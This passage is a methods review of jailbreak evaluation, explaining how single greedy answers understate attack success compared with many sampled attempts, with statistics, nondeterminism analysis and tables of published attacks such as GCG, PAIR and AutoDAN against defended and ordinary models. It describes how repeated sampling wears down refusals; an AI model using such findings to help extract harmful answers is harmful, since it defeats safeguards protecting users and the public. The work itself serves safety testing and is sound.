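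For those 454 pairings, the median number of queries an attacker should expect to need is two. This figure leaves out every request that was refused all 20 times. Twenty refusals in a row are compatible with a p of 10%, so the data cannot show what happens at a hundred attempts. The data also don't cover large models, though some evidence suggests that those vary too. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of cases on a single run and in 11% at least once in ten runs.

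The range of 18% to 28% also depends on how partial compliance is classified. The average share of requests with a changed verdict falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. The share also grows with the number of answers per request, for the same reason that ASR@N grows with N. A request with a p of 2% has a 10% chance of showing both verdicts within five answers and a 33% chance within 20. Such rates are therefore comparable between studies only when the number of answers is the same.

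The choice of requests may matter most. In a closer analysis of Llama, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. A test set without copyright requests would have made the model look much more stable.

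### Why verdicts flip while the rate stays put

The outcomes of many individual requests can change between runs while a model's attack success rate barely moves, because new successes on some requests offset lost successes on others. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, of which the model always refuses 900 and answers the other 100 harmfully half the time. A single run gives about 50 successes, or 5%, and 95% of runs will land between 4% and 6%. But any two runs will differ on about 50 requests, and after five runs about 94 of the 100 requests with variable outcomes will have had both a success and a failure.

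Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, give results from two runs of one test, in which four models faced 100 harmful requests written in look-alike characters. No model's refusal rate differed by more than one point between the runs. (All the rates were above 90%, which left them little room to move.)

So a high flip rate is weak evidence that a single-attempt model ranking is unreliable. It is better evidence that many requests have a p between 0 and 1, and repeated attempts at those requests raise the chance of a successful jailbreak.

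On Llama, the verdict on a single answer at temperature 0 matched the majority verdict on five such answers for 98.7% of requests, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that one answer is enough at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) but that higher temperatures need more. At temperature 1, even three answers reached only about 95% agreement.

That is sound advice for someone who wants the majority verdict. But if the model complies with a request in two of five attempts, the majority verdict is "refusal" even though an attacker who tries five times gets the harmful answer. The 98.7% figure also measures only how well one greedy answer predicts other greedy answers, not how the model behaves when it samples.

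### Error from the requests and error from the draws

An attack success rate can be off for two reasons: the test set contains one selection of requests out of many possible ones, and each answer is one draw out of many possible ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure both. With one answer per request, a success rate s on n requests has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

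and the 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either side. Take two models with success rates of 20% and 28% on 100 requests each. Their standard errors are 4.0 and 4.5 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 6.0 points. The gap is therefore 8 points, plus or minus about 12, and the model with the higher score could easily be the safer one.

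To separate the two sources, let the tester collect K answers to each request and average them. The variance of the overall rate (the square of its standard error) is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of requests and is large when some requests are much easier to break than others. The second comes from the random draws. Using more seeds raises K, which shrinks only the second term, while using more requests shrinks both.

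How much the extra seeds help depends on the model. Suppose the success rate is 20% on 100 requests. If every request has a 20% chance of success, all the error comes from randomness in sampling the answers, and ten seeds cut the standard error from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, ten seeds leave it at 4.0. Miller works out an intermediate case, in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests. Two answers per request cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

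In Larsen's data on plain requests, only 11.4% of pairings had mixed verdicts on full compliance, so the draws can account for at most about half of the variance. Even unlimited seeds would therefore narrow the error bar by about 30% at most. For the single-attempt rate, a tester with money to spend would do better to add requests than seeds, though ASR@N still needs repeated attempts.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two components data noise and prediction noise, and points out that the first can be irrelevant. Data noise comes from sampling the requests, so it doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the particular requests in the test. This might apply to a regulator with a fixed list of forbidden requests, but it doesn't apply to a leaderboard presented as a ranking of models by safety in general.

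Comparing two models request by request removes some of the error without requiring more data, because both models face the same easy and hard requests. In the example of 20% against 28%, if every request that broke the first model also broke the second, then eight requests broke only the second model, and the gap is 8 points plus or minus 5. If ten requests broke only the first model and 18 broke only the second, the gap is still 8 points, but the margin is plus or minus 10. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two percentages alone, so they need the verdicts on individual requests.

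Wang measured the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if each gives one answer per problem and the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, Wang found that once the comparison is paired, the random draw of answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions, so extra answers help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. These tests measure ability, though, and refusals may behave differently.

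Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise, even though this takes less compute than repeated sampling. On a test with one-word answers and p spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding turns every p above one half into 1 and every other p into 0. This removes the variance from sampling but triples the variance from the choice of requests, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single sampled answer also has a total variance of 1/4, so the greedy test is no more precise than one sampled run, and the tester can no longer improve it by averaging repeated answers.

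Greedy decoding can also shift the average. If p is spread evenly between 0 and two thirds, the sampled rate is 33% and the greedy rate is 25%. The shift is harder to predict in a jailbreak test because a long answer involves many token choices, and in Larsen's experiment the greedy rate was higher than the sampled rate.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

In Larsen's experiment, verdicts changed for 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature 0. Rounding in the processor's arithmetic, which Chao and colleagues call usually negligible, explains part of this. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

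Rounding makes results vary only if the order of the additions changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes that change to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch can affect how the chip groups its additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores on a busy server than on a quiet one, which occasionally changes the answer.

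Fixing the seed doesn't help, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, because a seed controls the random draws and greedy decoding makes none.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same harmless question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test, a batch of work that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with an improved version of them.

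*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* proposes storing the model's weights in 16-bit numbers to save memory but computing in 32-bit. This makes rounding errors smaller, so they are less likely to change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

Larsen compared the text of the greedy answers and found that Llama gave five identical answers for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Most of the variation in text did not change the verdict.

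The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text. Among requests with five identical answers, it gave mixed verdicts on 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Larsen treats those nine as a lower bound on how many of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the remaining requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81, but nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The judge's inconsistency may therefore explain some of Llama's advantage in stability over Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. Larsen could not run this check on Qwen 3 or Gemma.

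### A much lower rate in a paired test

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, isolated the effect of batching by giving three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters the same prompts at temperature 0 and varying the batch size from 1 to 32. Kadadekar included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as well as safety prompts, to check whether batching changes refusals more than other answers.

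Automatic scoring found changed verdicts in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the others. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the rest were reworded refusals that the scoring rules had misread. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

A larger, automatically scored study of 15 models found that verdicts changed at rates from 0.00% to 2.39%, with no general tendency for safety verdicts to change more than others. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its text at all (correlation 0.91). The changes partly cancel in an overall success rate, because 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way.

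Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases on one machine. Twenty-two verdicts changed with the standard software, but no verdicts or text changed with routines whose results don't depend on batch size. Batching therefore caused the changes for these models and this software.

Kadadekar's 0.16% and Larsen's 5% to 12% measure different things. Larsen counts a request if any of five answers gets a different verdict, while Kadadekar compares one serving condition with another. When one answer's verdict differs from the other four, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so a five-answer rate of 5% corresponds to about 2% per pair. On this per-pair measure, Llama and Gemma fall inside the range Kadadekar found across 15 models before manual correction, and the two Qwen models are above it, at roughly 4% and 5%.

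Several other differences have the same effect. Larsen uses three labels, so a change between refusal and partial compliance counts. Nobody removed misjudged cases by hand, and the judge added noise, which was considerable for Qwen 2.5. Larsen's test set also included the unstable copyright requests, whereas Kadadekar's safety prompts included questions about social bias. How much each difference contributes is unknown, and the correction to 0.16% rests on one reviewer's reading. The raw rates are the fairer comparison. Based on them, batching appears to change about one or two verdicts in a hundred between greedy runs on a susceptible model, and almost none on others.

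An effect of that size could change the order of two models that are one point apart, but it could not plausibly produce the 8-point gap in the earlier example, where the choice of 100 requests causes far more error.

### A hundred answers to each request

Larsen's 20 answers per request are enough to detect a p of 10% or more fairly reliably. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) used fewer requests and collected more answers to each, a method based on stress tests for electronics. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. Broadwater then compared the results with a shallow test that collected only three answers to each of the same prompts at temperature 0.

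In the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. In the deep test at the same temperature, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's answers failed and 19.5% of Gemma's did. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid a large difference in reliability.

The size of the difference depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Answers counted as failures | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
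|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful, or no clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| The above, or gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse under all three definitions, so the two models rank in the same order as in the shallow test, but the gap between them is wider.

The explanation also has a problem, because taking more answers makes an average more precise but does not push it in any particular direction. The shallow score gives full marks for a safe answer and half marks for one that fails to refuse clearly. On that scale, the 100-answer results come to about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, well below the shallow scores. With 270 answers in the shallow test, chance is very unlikely to explain drops of that size. Something other than the number of answers must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the judging, so the contrast is poor evidence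 that depth alone reveals hidden failures.

The deep results are still useful by themselves because they show a roughly fourfold difference in harmful answers between two models that would score as equally safe on many benchmarks. But they are less precise than 9,000 independent answers per model would be. At temperature 0, the answers to one prompt differ only through the numerical effects described above, so many of the 100 answers to each prompt are nearly identical. There are also only 90 prompts. If most of them always fail or always pass, Gemma's 19.5% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

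Temperature had little effect on the failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 7B. For GPT-OSS, the rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the drop could reflect less gibberish rather than fewer harmful answers. These results and Larsen's give little support to the idea that a higher temperature reliably raises the single-attempt rate.

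### When the seed belongs to the training run

The seed discussed so far controls how a finished model picks its tokens. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and these have their own seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined both kinds of seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and earlier work had shown that it can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless.

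The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary sets of instructions and answers. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. With some variants, this made 150 saved models. They tested each one on the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, at temperatures 0 and 0.7.

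In every case, fine-tuning on these data raised the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied with the training seed. In the most extreme of about 20 cases, the same Llama model with the same data and settings fulfilled from 73% to 82% of requests, depending on the seed. That range is too wide to come from the sampling of answers alone, because five repeated scores of a single model on 440 fixed requests would typically span less than 5 points. The typical case had a range narrower than 9 points, but the training seed does appear to produce models that differ in safety.

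The researchers also tested individual models five times each at temperature 0.7. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Fine-tuning would have this effect if it moved requests from near-certain refusal to an intermediate p, but the study did not measure p for individual requests.

The effect of temperature again differed between models. The fine-tuned Llama models on average fulfilled more requests at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with a single training run could have found the opposite.

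This affects any ranking of training methods or defences, because a method that looks safer after one training run may have had a lucky seed. Sampling more answers from the same model can't correct for that, since it only averages out the randomness in sampling. The correction requires repeating the training with different seeds, which takes far more compute. Fraser and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model are worth more than single runs of five models.

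## Experiments that give the attacker many attempts

Measuring ASR@N alongside the usual single greedy answer is the most direct way to find out whether greedy decoding understates risk. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran five published attacks against four open models on the first 100 HarmBench requests, and sampled the repeated answers at temperature 0.7. The StrongREJECT judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores above 0.5 as harmful.

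Two of the models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, are ordinary releases, and the other two have extra defences. One is a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a kind of training meant to disrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. The other is a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to resume refusing even after it has begun to comply. The table shows the models' results under GCG, the automated search that also appears in HarmBench.

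| Target model | One greedy answer | Fifty sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% | 52% |

The greedy test understates the attack success rate with fifty attempts by 9 to 67 percentage points across the four models. Because the gap varies so much between models, it can also change their ranking.

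### Two ordinary models change places

Gemma looks much safer than Llama 3.1 with one greedy answer, but slightly less safe with fifty answers. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe harmful answers. More requests have a small p against Gemma, and that chance adds up over fifty attempts, while more requests have a p close to zero against Llama 3.1.

The two halves of the reversal are not equally well supported. On 100 requests, the 17-point gap at one answer is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 8-point gap at fifty answers is only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time. (Both figures treat the two models' results as independent. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it needs the verdicts on individual requests.)

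Gemma's rate rose by 67 points and Llama 3.1's by 42, a difference of about three standard errors. So the data show fairly clearly that Gemma's advantage at one attempt disappears with more attempts, but only suggest that Gemma becomes the less safe of the two.

Beyer and colleagues also report a second set of GCG results, which may differ from the first because they matched compute across models. In this set, Gemma goes from 25% to 73% and Llama 3.1 from 32% to 65%. The order reverses again, but neither gap between the models is much more than one standard error.

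Judging errors add further doubt. Two people checked 400 answers that the judge had called harmful. They confirmed 59% of the greedy answers and 54% of the sampled answers that were the only apparent success for their request. After a correction for judging errors, Gemma still does worse at fifty answers, by 70% to 62%. But the correction uses the same error rates for every model. If the judge wrongly calls answers harmful more often for a model as small as Gemma, the real gap could be smaller or absent.

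### Two hardened models that look alike

The result is clearer for the two models with extra defences. With one greedy answer per request, attacks succeed on 2% and 4% of requests, a difference of two requests, which is less than one standard error. With fifty answers, they succeed on 11% and 52%, a difference of about seven standard errors. The two models look almost equally safe on the greedy result, but a persistent attacker using GCG would succeed on about five times as many requests against one as against the other.

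Models that tie on a single-attempt test can separate when the attacker gets more attempts. This failure differs from a ranking reversal and may be more common among well-defended models. When every model scores close to zero, a single-attempt test can barely separate them, and it doesn't show differences in how quickly their rates grow.

The other four attacks show how far these results generalise. Each cell in the table below gives the rate for one greedy answer, then for fifty sampled answers. The GCG row uses the second set of results.

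| Attack | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | 4% → 13% | 12% → 54% |
| GCG | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% | 3% → 12% | 6% → 37% |
| PAIR | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 12% |
| BEAST | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 4% |

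The gap between the hardened models is wide under GCG and the closely related REINFORCE-GCG, but much smaller under PAIR. Both models stay below 10% under AutoDAN and BEAST. The defences seem to differ mainly in how well they resist GCG-style attacks.

For Gemma and Llama 3.1, the choice of attack matters at least as much as the number of attempts. Their order reverses between one answer and fifty only under GCG. Under REINFORCE-GCG they tie at one answer, and at fifty Gemma is worse by 16 points, or 2.7 standard errors. Under BEAST, Llama 3.1 is clearly worse at fifty. Averaged over the five attacks, Gemma scores 30% and Llama 3.1 scores 35% at one answer, while at fifty Gemma scores 65% and Llama 3.1 scores 63%. A leaderboard based on these averages would show a small difference shrinking to a near tie.

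On each of the four models, the five attacks rank in the same order at one answer and at fifty, apart from ties. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, measured a reversal between attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Beyer and colleagues did find one change of order, between two versions of GCG with different objectives. On Llama 3.1, the standard version leads by 37% to 29% at one answer and trails by 79% to 84% at fifty, but the gap at fifty is less than one standard error.

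### Greedy decoding or too few answers?

The comparison between one answer and fifty changes both the number of answers and the temperature. Beyer and colleagues used greedy decoding for the single answer because they kept each attack's original evaluation, but they sampled the fifty answers at temperature 0.7. The higher rate with fifty answers could in principle come from the temperature instead of the number of answers.

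Across the experiments, the average success rate was 16.4% for greedy answers and 14.1% for single sampled answers, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). This doesn't prove the two rates are equal, but if greedy decoding understated the risk from a single attempt, the sampled rate should be higher. The increase in success rate with fifty answers therefore comes from collecting more answers. The average could still hide a difference for a particular model or attack.

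*PoisonForge* (2026) directly compared greedy decoding with sampling and also found little difference. It tested models whose training data an attacker had tampered with, so it provides little evidence about refusals. The average attack success rate was 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling, and the 48 combinations of model and tampering method ranked in almost exactly the same order under both (rank correlation 0.991).

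Beyer and colleagues also sent the models plain requests with no attack, which separates the effect of temperature from the effect of repetition. One greedy answer broke 16% of requests on Llama 3.1 and 8% on Gemma. Sampled answers gave these rates:

| Answers per request | Llama 3.1, temperature 0.7 | Llama 3.1, temperature 1 | Gemma, temperature 0.7 | Gemma, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
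| 1 | 12% | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| 100 | 44% | 56% | 32% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 71% | 45% | 51% |

With one answer, the temperature makes no visible difference. At 1,000 answers, the higher temperature adds 10 points on Llama 3.1 and 6 on Gemma. This would happen if the higher temperature gave some nearly safe requests a small chance of success while slightly lowering the chance on easy ones, leaving the average p almost unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that raising the temperature barely changed the single-attempt rate but increased the best-of-many rate. However, on Llama 3.1, harmfulness over 1,000 answers peaked near temperature 1 and fell at higher temperatures, where answers became incoherent.

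Gemma stays safer than Llama 3.1 at every budget in this table, so repetition alone doesn't reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues also saw success grow when they repeated 50 plain requests 100 times each on Llama 2, although how much it grew depended heavily on the judge.

### Whether a successful prompt works again

Testers often archive prompts that have worked and replay them later. Replaying a prompt once gives a poor estimate of what it can do. The experiment by Hughes and colleagues described earlier, in which they ran successful prompts another 100 times, covered six commercial models from 2024, all now superseded. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again between 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0 the range was 15% to 52%. Averaged over the six models in their table, the figures are about 29% and 33%. (The table's caption gives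 32% and 47%, which its own entries do not produce.)

These averages are similar, but they have different consequences for an attacker. A prompt that works 29% of the time at temperature 1 has an 82% chance of working at least once in five attempts. At temperature 0, a prompt tends to work either every time or never. A company that serves its model at temperature 0 therefore gives an attacker little to gain from repeating a failed prompt, but makes a successful one more dependable.

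In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked how many prompts succeed every time. They ran four attacks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and required each prompt to pass ten judgements in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single judgement. PAIR, for example, dropped from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge changing its verdict rather than the target changing its answer, and it doesn't measure how reliably the prompts work.

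In the same experiment, changing the target's temperature from 0 to 1 moved success rates by up to 18 points in no consistent direction, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that authors need not report the target's temperature. That conclusion is too strong, because they evaluated the attacks on ten requests and did not examine how success grows over many answers, which is where temperature mattered in the data from Beyer and colleagues.

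### Harmful answers that sampling rarely reaches

Even a thousand random answers can miss an answer the model can produce. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, searched systematically for harmful answers to prompts that existing attacks had generated. They used 128 requests and allowed up to ten minutes per prompt. The share of prompts with a harmful answer rose from 25% under greedy decoding to 39% under the search on Llama 3.1, and from 13% to 47% on Qwen 3. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because each model's prompts came from a different attack.

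Unlike repeated sampling, a directed search steers generation towards harmful answers, which someone using an ordinary chat window cannot do, so its rates are not ASR@N. They show that harmful answers exist, but not how often a user would get one. Lin and colleagues use a probability threshold that compares the probability of one particular answer with that of a typical answer of the same length. They describe it as corresponding to jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but any single long answer is extremely unlikely, so the chance of getting some harmful answer could be far higher or lower than that.

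The method of exploration also affects how models compare. With plain requests and no attack, Lin and colleagues gave repeated sampling the same number of generated tokens as the search:

| Target model | Repeated sampling | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |

The two Llama models are nearly tied under sampling but 11 points apart under the search. Qwen 2.5 32B looks slightly worse than the smaller Llama under sampling and better under the search, but neither gap is conclusive with 128 requests. The search ran out of time on 41% (larger Llama) to 70% (smaller Llama) of prompts, and it might have found more harmful answers with more time.

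Decoding settings changed the results far more than the number of answers did. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search found harmful answers to 24% of requests under the default settings and to over 90% under other rules for excluding unlikely tokens. Since the search counts any sufficiently probable harmful answer, these figures mostly measure which answers the settings leave available. They are a reason to test a model under the settings its users can choose, but they don't mean an ordinary attacker would succeed 90% of the time.

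### Larger and closed models

Beyer and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They repeated two of the attacks on Llama 3.1 70B and found that sampling more answers raised the attacks' success rate there too, but they did not test whether the model's ranking against other models changed.

Feng and colleagues report the most detailed measurements for closed models. On GPT-4.1-mini, their three attacks reached success rates of 99%, 83% and 67% after 200 attempts, as scored by HarmBench's judge. The attacks rank in the same order after 1,000 attempts, so a tester could find the long-run ranking on this model with a fifth of the attempts.

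In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), more attempts narrowed the gap between two models without reversing their order. The study tested an attack that evolves its prompts on OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B. Under the looser of two definitions of success, the attack's success rate rose from 40% to 90% on the larger model and from 76% to 100% on the smaller one between the smallest and largest budgets reported. Part of this narrowing was unavoidable because the rate on the smaller model could not exceed 100%. Under the stricter definition, the gap fell only from 20 points to 18. The study notes that limiting attempts protects the stronger model more, which fits these numbers, since attacks on the weaker model succeed early anyway.

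*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that most successes against recent closed models come early. Under TAP, an attack that refines its prompts in steps, 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. A test limited to one step would still have missed nearly half of the successes, although the study emphasises the falling returns from later steps. If the two models faced equal numbers of attempts, they ranked in the same order after the first step as at the end.

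Each later step in these attacks uses a revised prompt, so the results don't show how much of any gain comes from extra attempts rather than from the revisions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining single-attempt, repeated-attempt and multi-turn results into one robustness curve for this reason. It also recommends choosing the budgets before the test. Otherwise, an evaluator could look at the whole curve and report whichever point puts a favoured model ahead.

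### The case for greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, another laboratory using the same model and software can reproduce a result almost exactly, and nobody can improve a score by trying several seeds and publishing the best. Greedy decoding also makes it easier to test a change to a model. If a developer adds safety training and a greedy answer turns from harmful to safe, random sampling cannot be the cause, so the developer can examine that request to look for the reason.

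A before-and-after test with greedy decoding can miss a large improvement. If the new training lowers p, the chance that a single sampled attempt succeeds, from 4% to 0.4% on every request, the greedy success rate would probably be 0% both times, while ASR@50, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, would fall from 87% to 18%. A greedy test can also show a large change when p has hardly changed. If harmful and safe openings are almost equally probable, a tiny change to the model can flip the greedy answer while barely changing p.

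In Miller's worked example, a greedy run was no more precise than a single sampled run, so low noise is a weaker reason to use greedy decoding than it seems. Sampling is also repeatable if the tester records the seeds, apart from rounding and batching effects, which greedy runs share. Recorded seeds help less when comparing an old model with a new one, because once the two models write different words, the same random draw no longer selects comparable tokens. The tester then has to average over several answers.

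For hosted models, neither a fixed seed nor temperature 0 guarantees identical results. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI offers a seed setting and an identifier that helps users detect changes to its systems, but promises only that outputs will be mostly consistent. They also cite earlier work in which accuracy on some tasks varied by more than ten percentage points across repeated runs at temperature 0.

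Joshi and colleagues make the broadest case against deterministic testing. They distinguish bitwise determinism, where every run gives the same text, from distributional reproducibility, where separate runs give the same success rates within sampling error. They accept that identical text is valuable for debugging, audits and checking that updates haven't broken anything. But a safety ranking needs only distributional reproducibility, because it compares success rates rather than individual texts.

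They say a request carries "concealed risk" if its greedy answer is safe but at least one of several sampled answers is harmful. Counting such requests would show directly what a greedy test misses. Their formula instead treats the difference between the greedy and repeated-sampling rates as concealed risk, which is correct only if every request with a harmful greedy answer also yields a harmful sampled one. If a request has a harmful greedy answer but each sample has only a 10% chance of being harmful, there is a 43% chance that eight samples will all be safe. Such requests can offset some of the concealed risk in the difference. The paper's table of concealed risk for seven models reports simulations, so Beyer and colleagues still provide the best measurements of the effect.

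The remaining practical objection is that fifty answers per request require fifty times as much generation and judging as one. Testers can reduce this work by collecting fewer sampled answers, without switching to greedy decoding. One sampled answer takes about as much compute as one greedy answer, and a tester can later add more samples to it to estimate ASR@N.

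## Published attack comparisons recomputed on equal terms

Beyer and colleagues ran all five attacks themselves, so they could compare one answer per request with fifty on the same requests. Many attack rankings instead compare success rates from different papers, measured with different numbers of attempts.

The published rates are mostly reproducible, but an attack ranking can mislead even when every number in it can be reproduced. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran each one under its own paper's settings. Their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, but some were higher and others lower, so the mean signed difference was only +0.26 points. The true agreement is probably a little worse, because they reworked an attack if its rate came out more than ten points too low but not if it came out too high.

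### When two success rates are comparable

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues start by distinguishing an estimate, the number a study computes, from an estimand, the quantity that number is meant to approximate. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one. The gap can't show which treatment is better, however many patients took part. A significance test doesn't help, because it only addresses chance.

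For a jailbreak test, they define the estimand by three things: what counts as a harmful answer, which population of harmful requests the test is about, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. The judge and the test set are practical stand-ins for the first two. The number of attempts is one of the conditions, so ASR@1 and ASR@392 are different estimands even if papers call both "ASR".

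They then give two conditions that together make a comparison sound. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each success rate measures its estimand accurately. This condition fails if, for example, the judge makes more errors on one attack's answers than on the other's. Using the same test set, judge and settings throughout doesn't guarantee measurement validity.

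### A lead of 58 points

Their main case is the comparison, described earlier, of 392 answers with one. It comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who got harmful answers from open models by changing only the decoding settings. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for this method and 0.31 for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat.

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote out what each figure estimates. GCG spent 500 steps improving its prompt for a request, and the model then gave one answer to the final prompt under one fixed configuration, $\phi_0$. With $x$ for a request, $x'$ for the final prompt, $L$ for the target model and $J$ for the judge, the estimand is

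$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}}=\Pr_x\big[J(L(x';\phi_0))=1\big]$$

The other method took eight answers under each of 49 configurations, $\Phi$, and a request counted as broken if the best of the 392 passed:

$$\alpha_{\text{settings}}=\Pr_x\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ \max_{k\le 8}\ J(L(x;\phi)_k)=1\Big]$$

(This assumes the judge picks the best answer. A separate scoring model actually does, but that makes only a modest difference.) If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 98%. The second estimand could therefore be very high even if no decoding setting made the model noticeably less safe.

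Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the same 100 requests to test whether the settings mattered. They collected 49 answers under each of the 49 configurations, about 240,000 answers per model, and added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2. On the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature and as top-k and top-p admitted more tokens.

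Both results can be true because ASR@N depends on how p is spread across requests as well as on its average. When the researchers plotted p for each request, they found that a higher temperature lowered it for many requests but lifted others from practically zero to a small positive value. An invented test of 100 requests shows the effect:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| p for each of 20 easy requests | 100% | 80% |
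| p for each of 80 hard requests | 0% | 5% |
| Single-attempt rate | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-49 rate | 20% | 94% |

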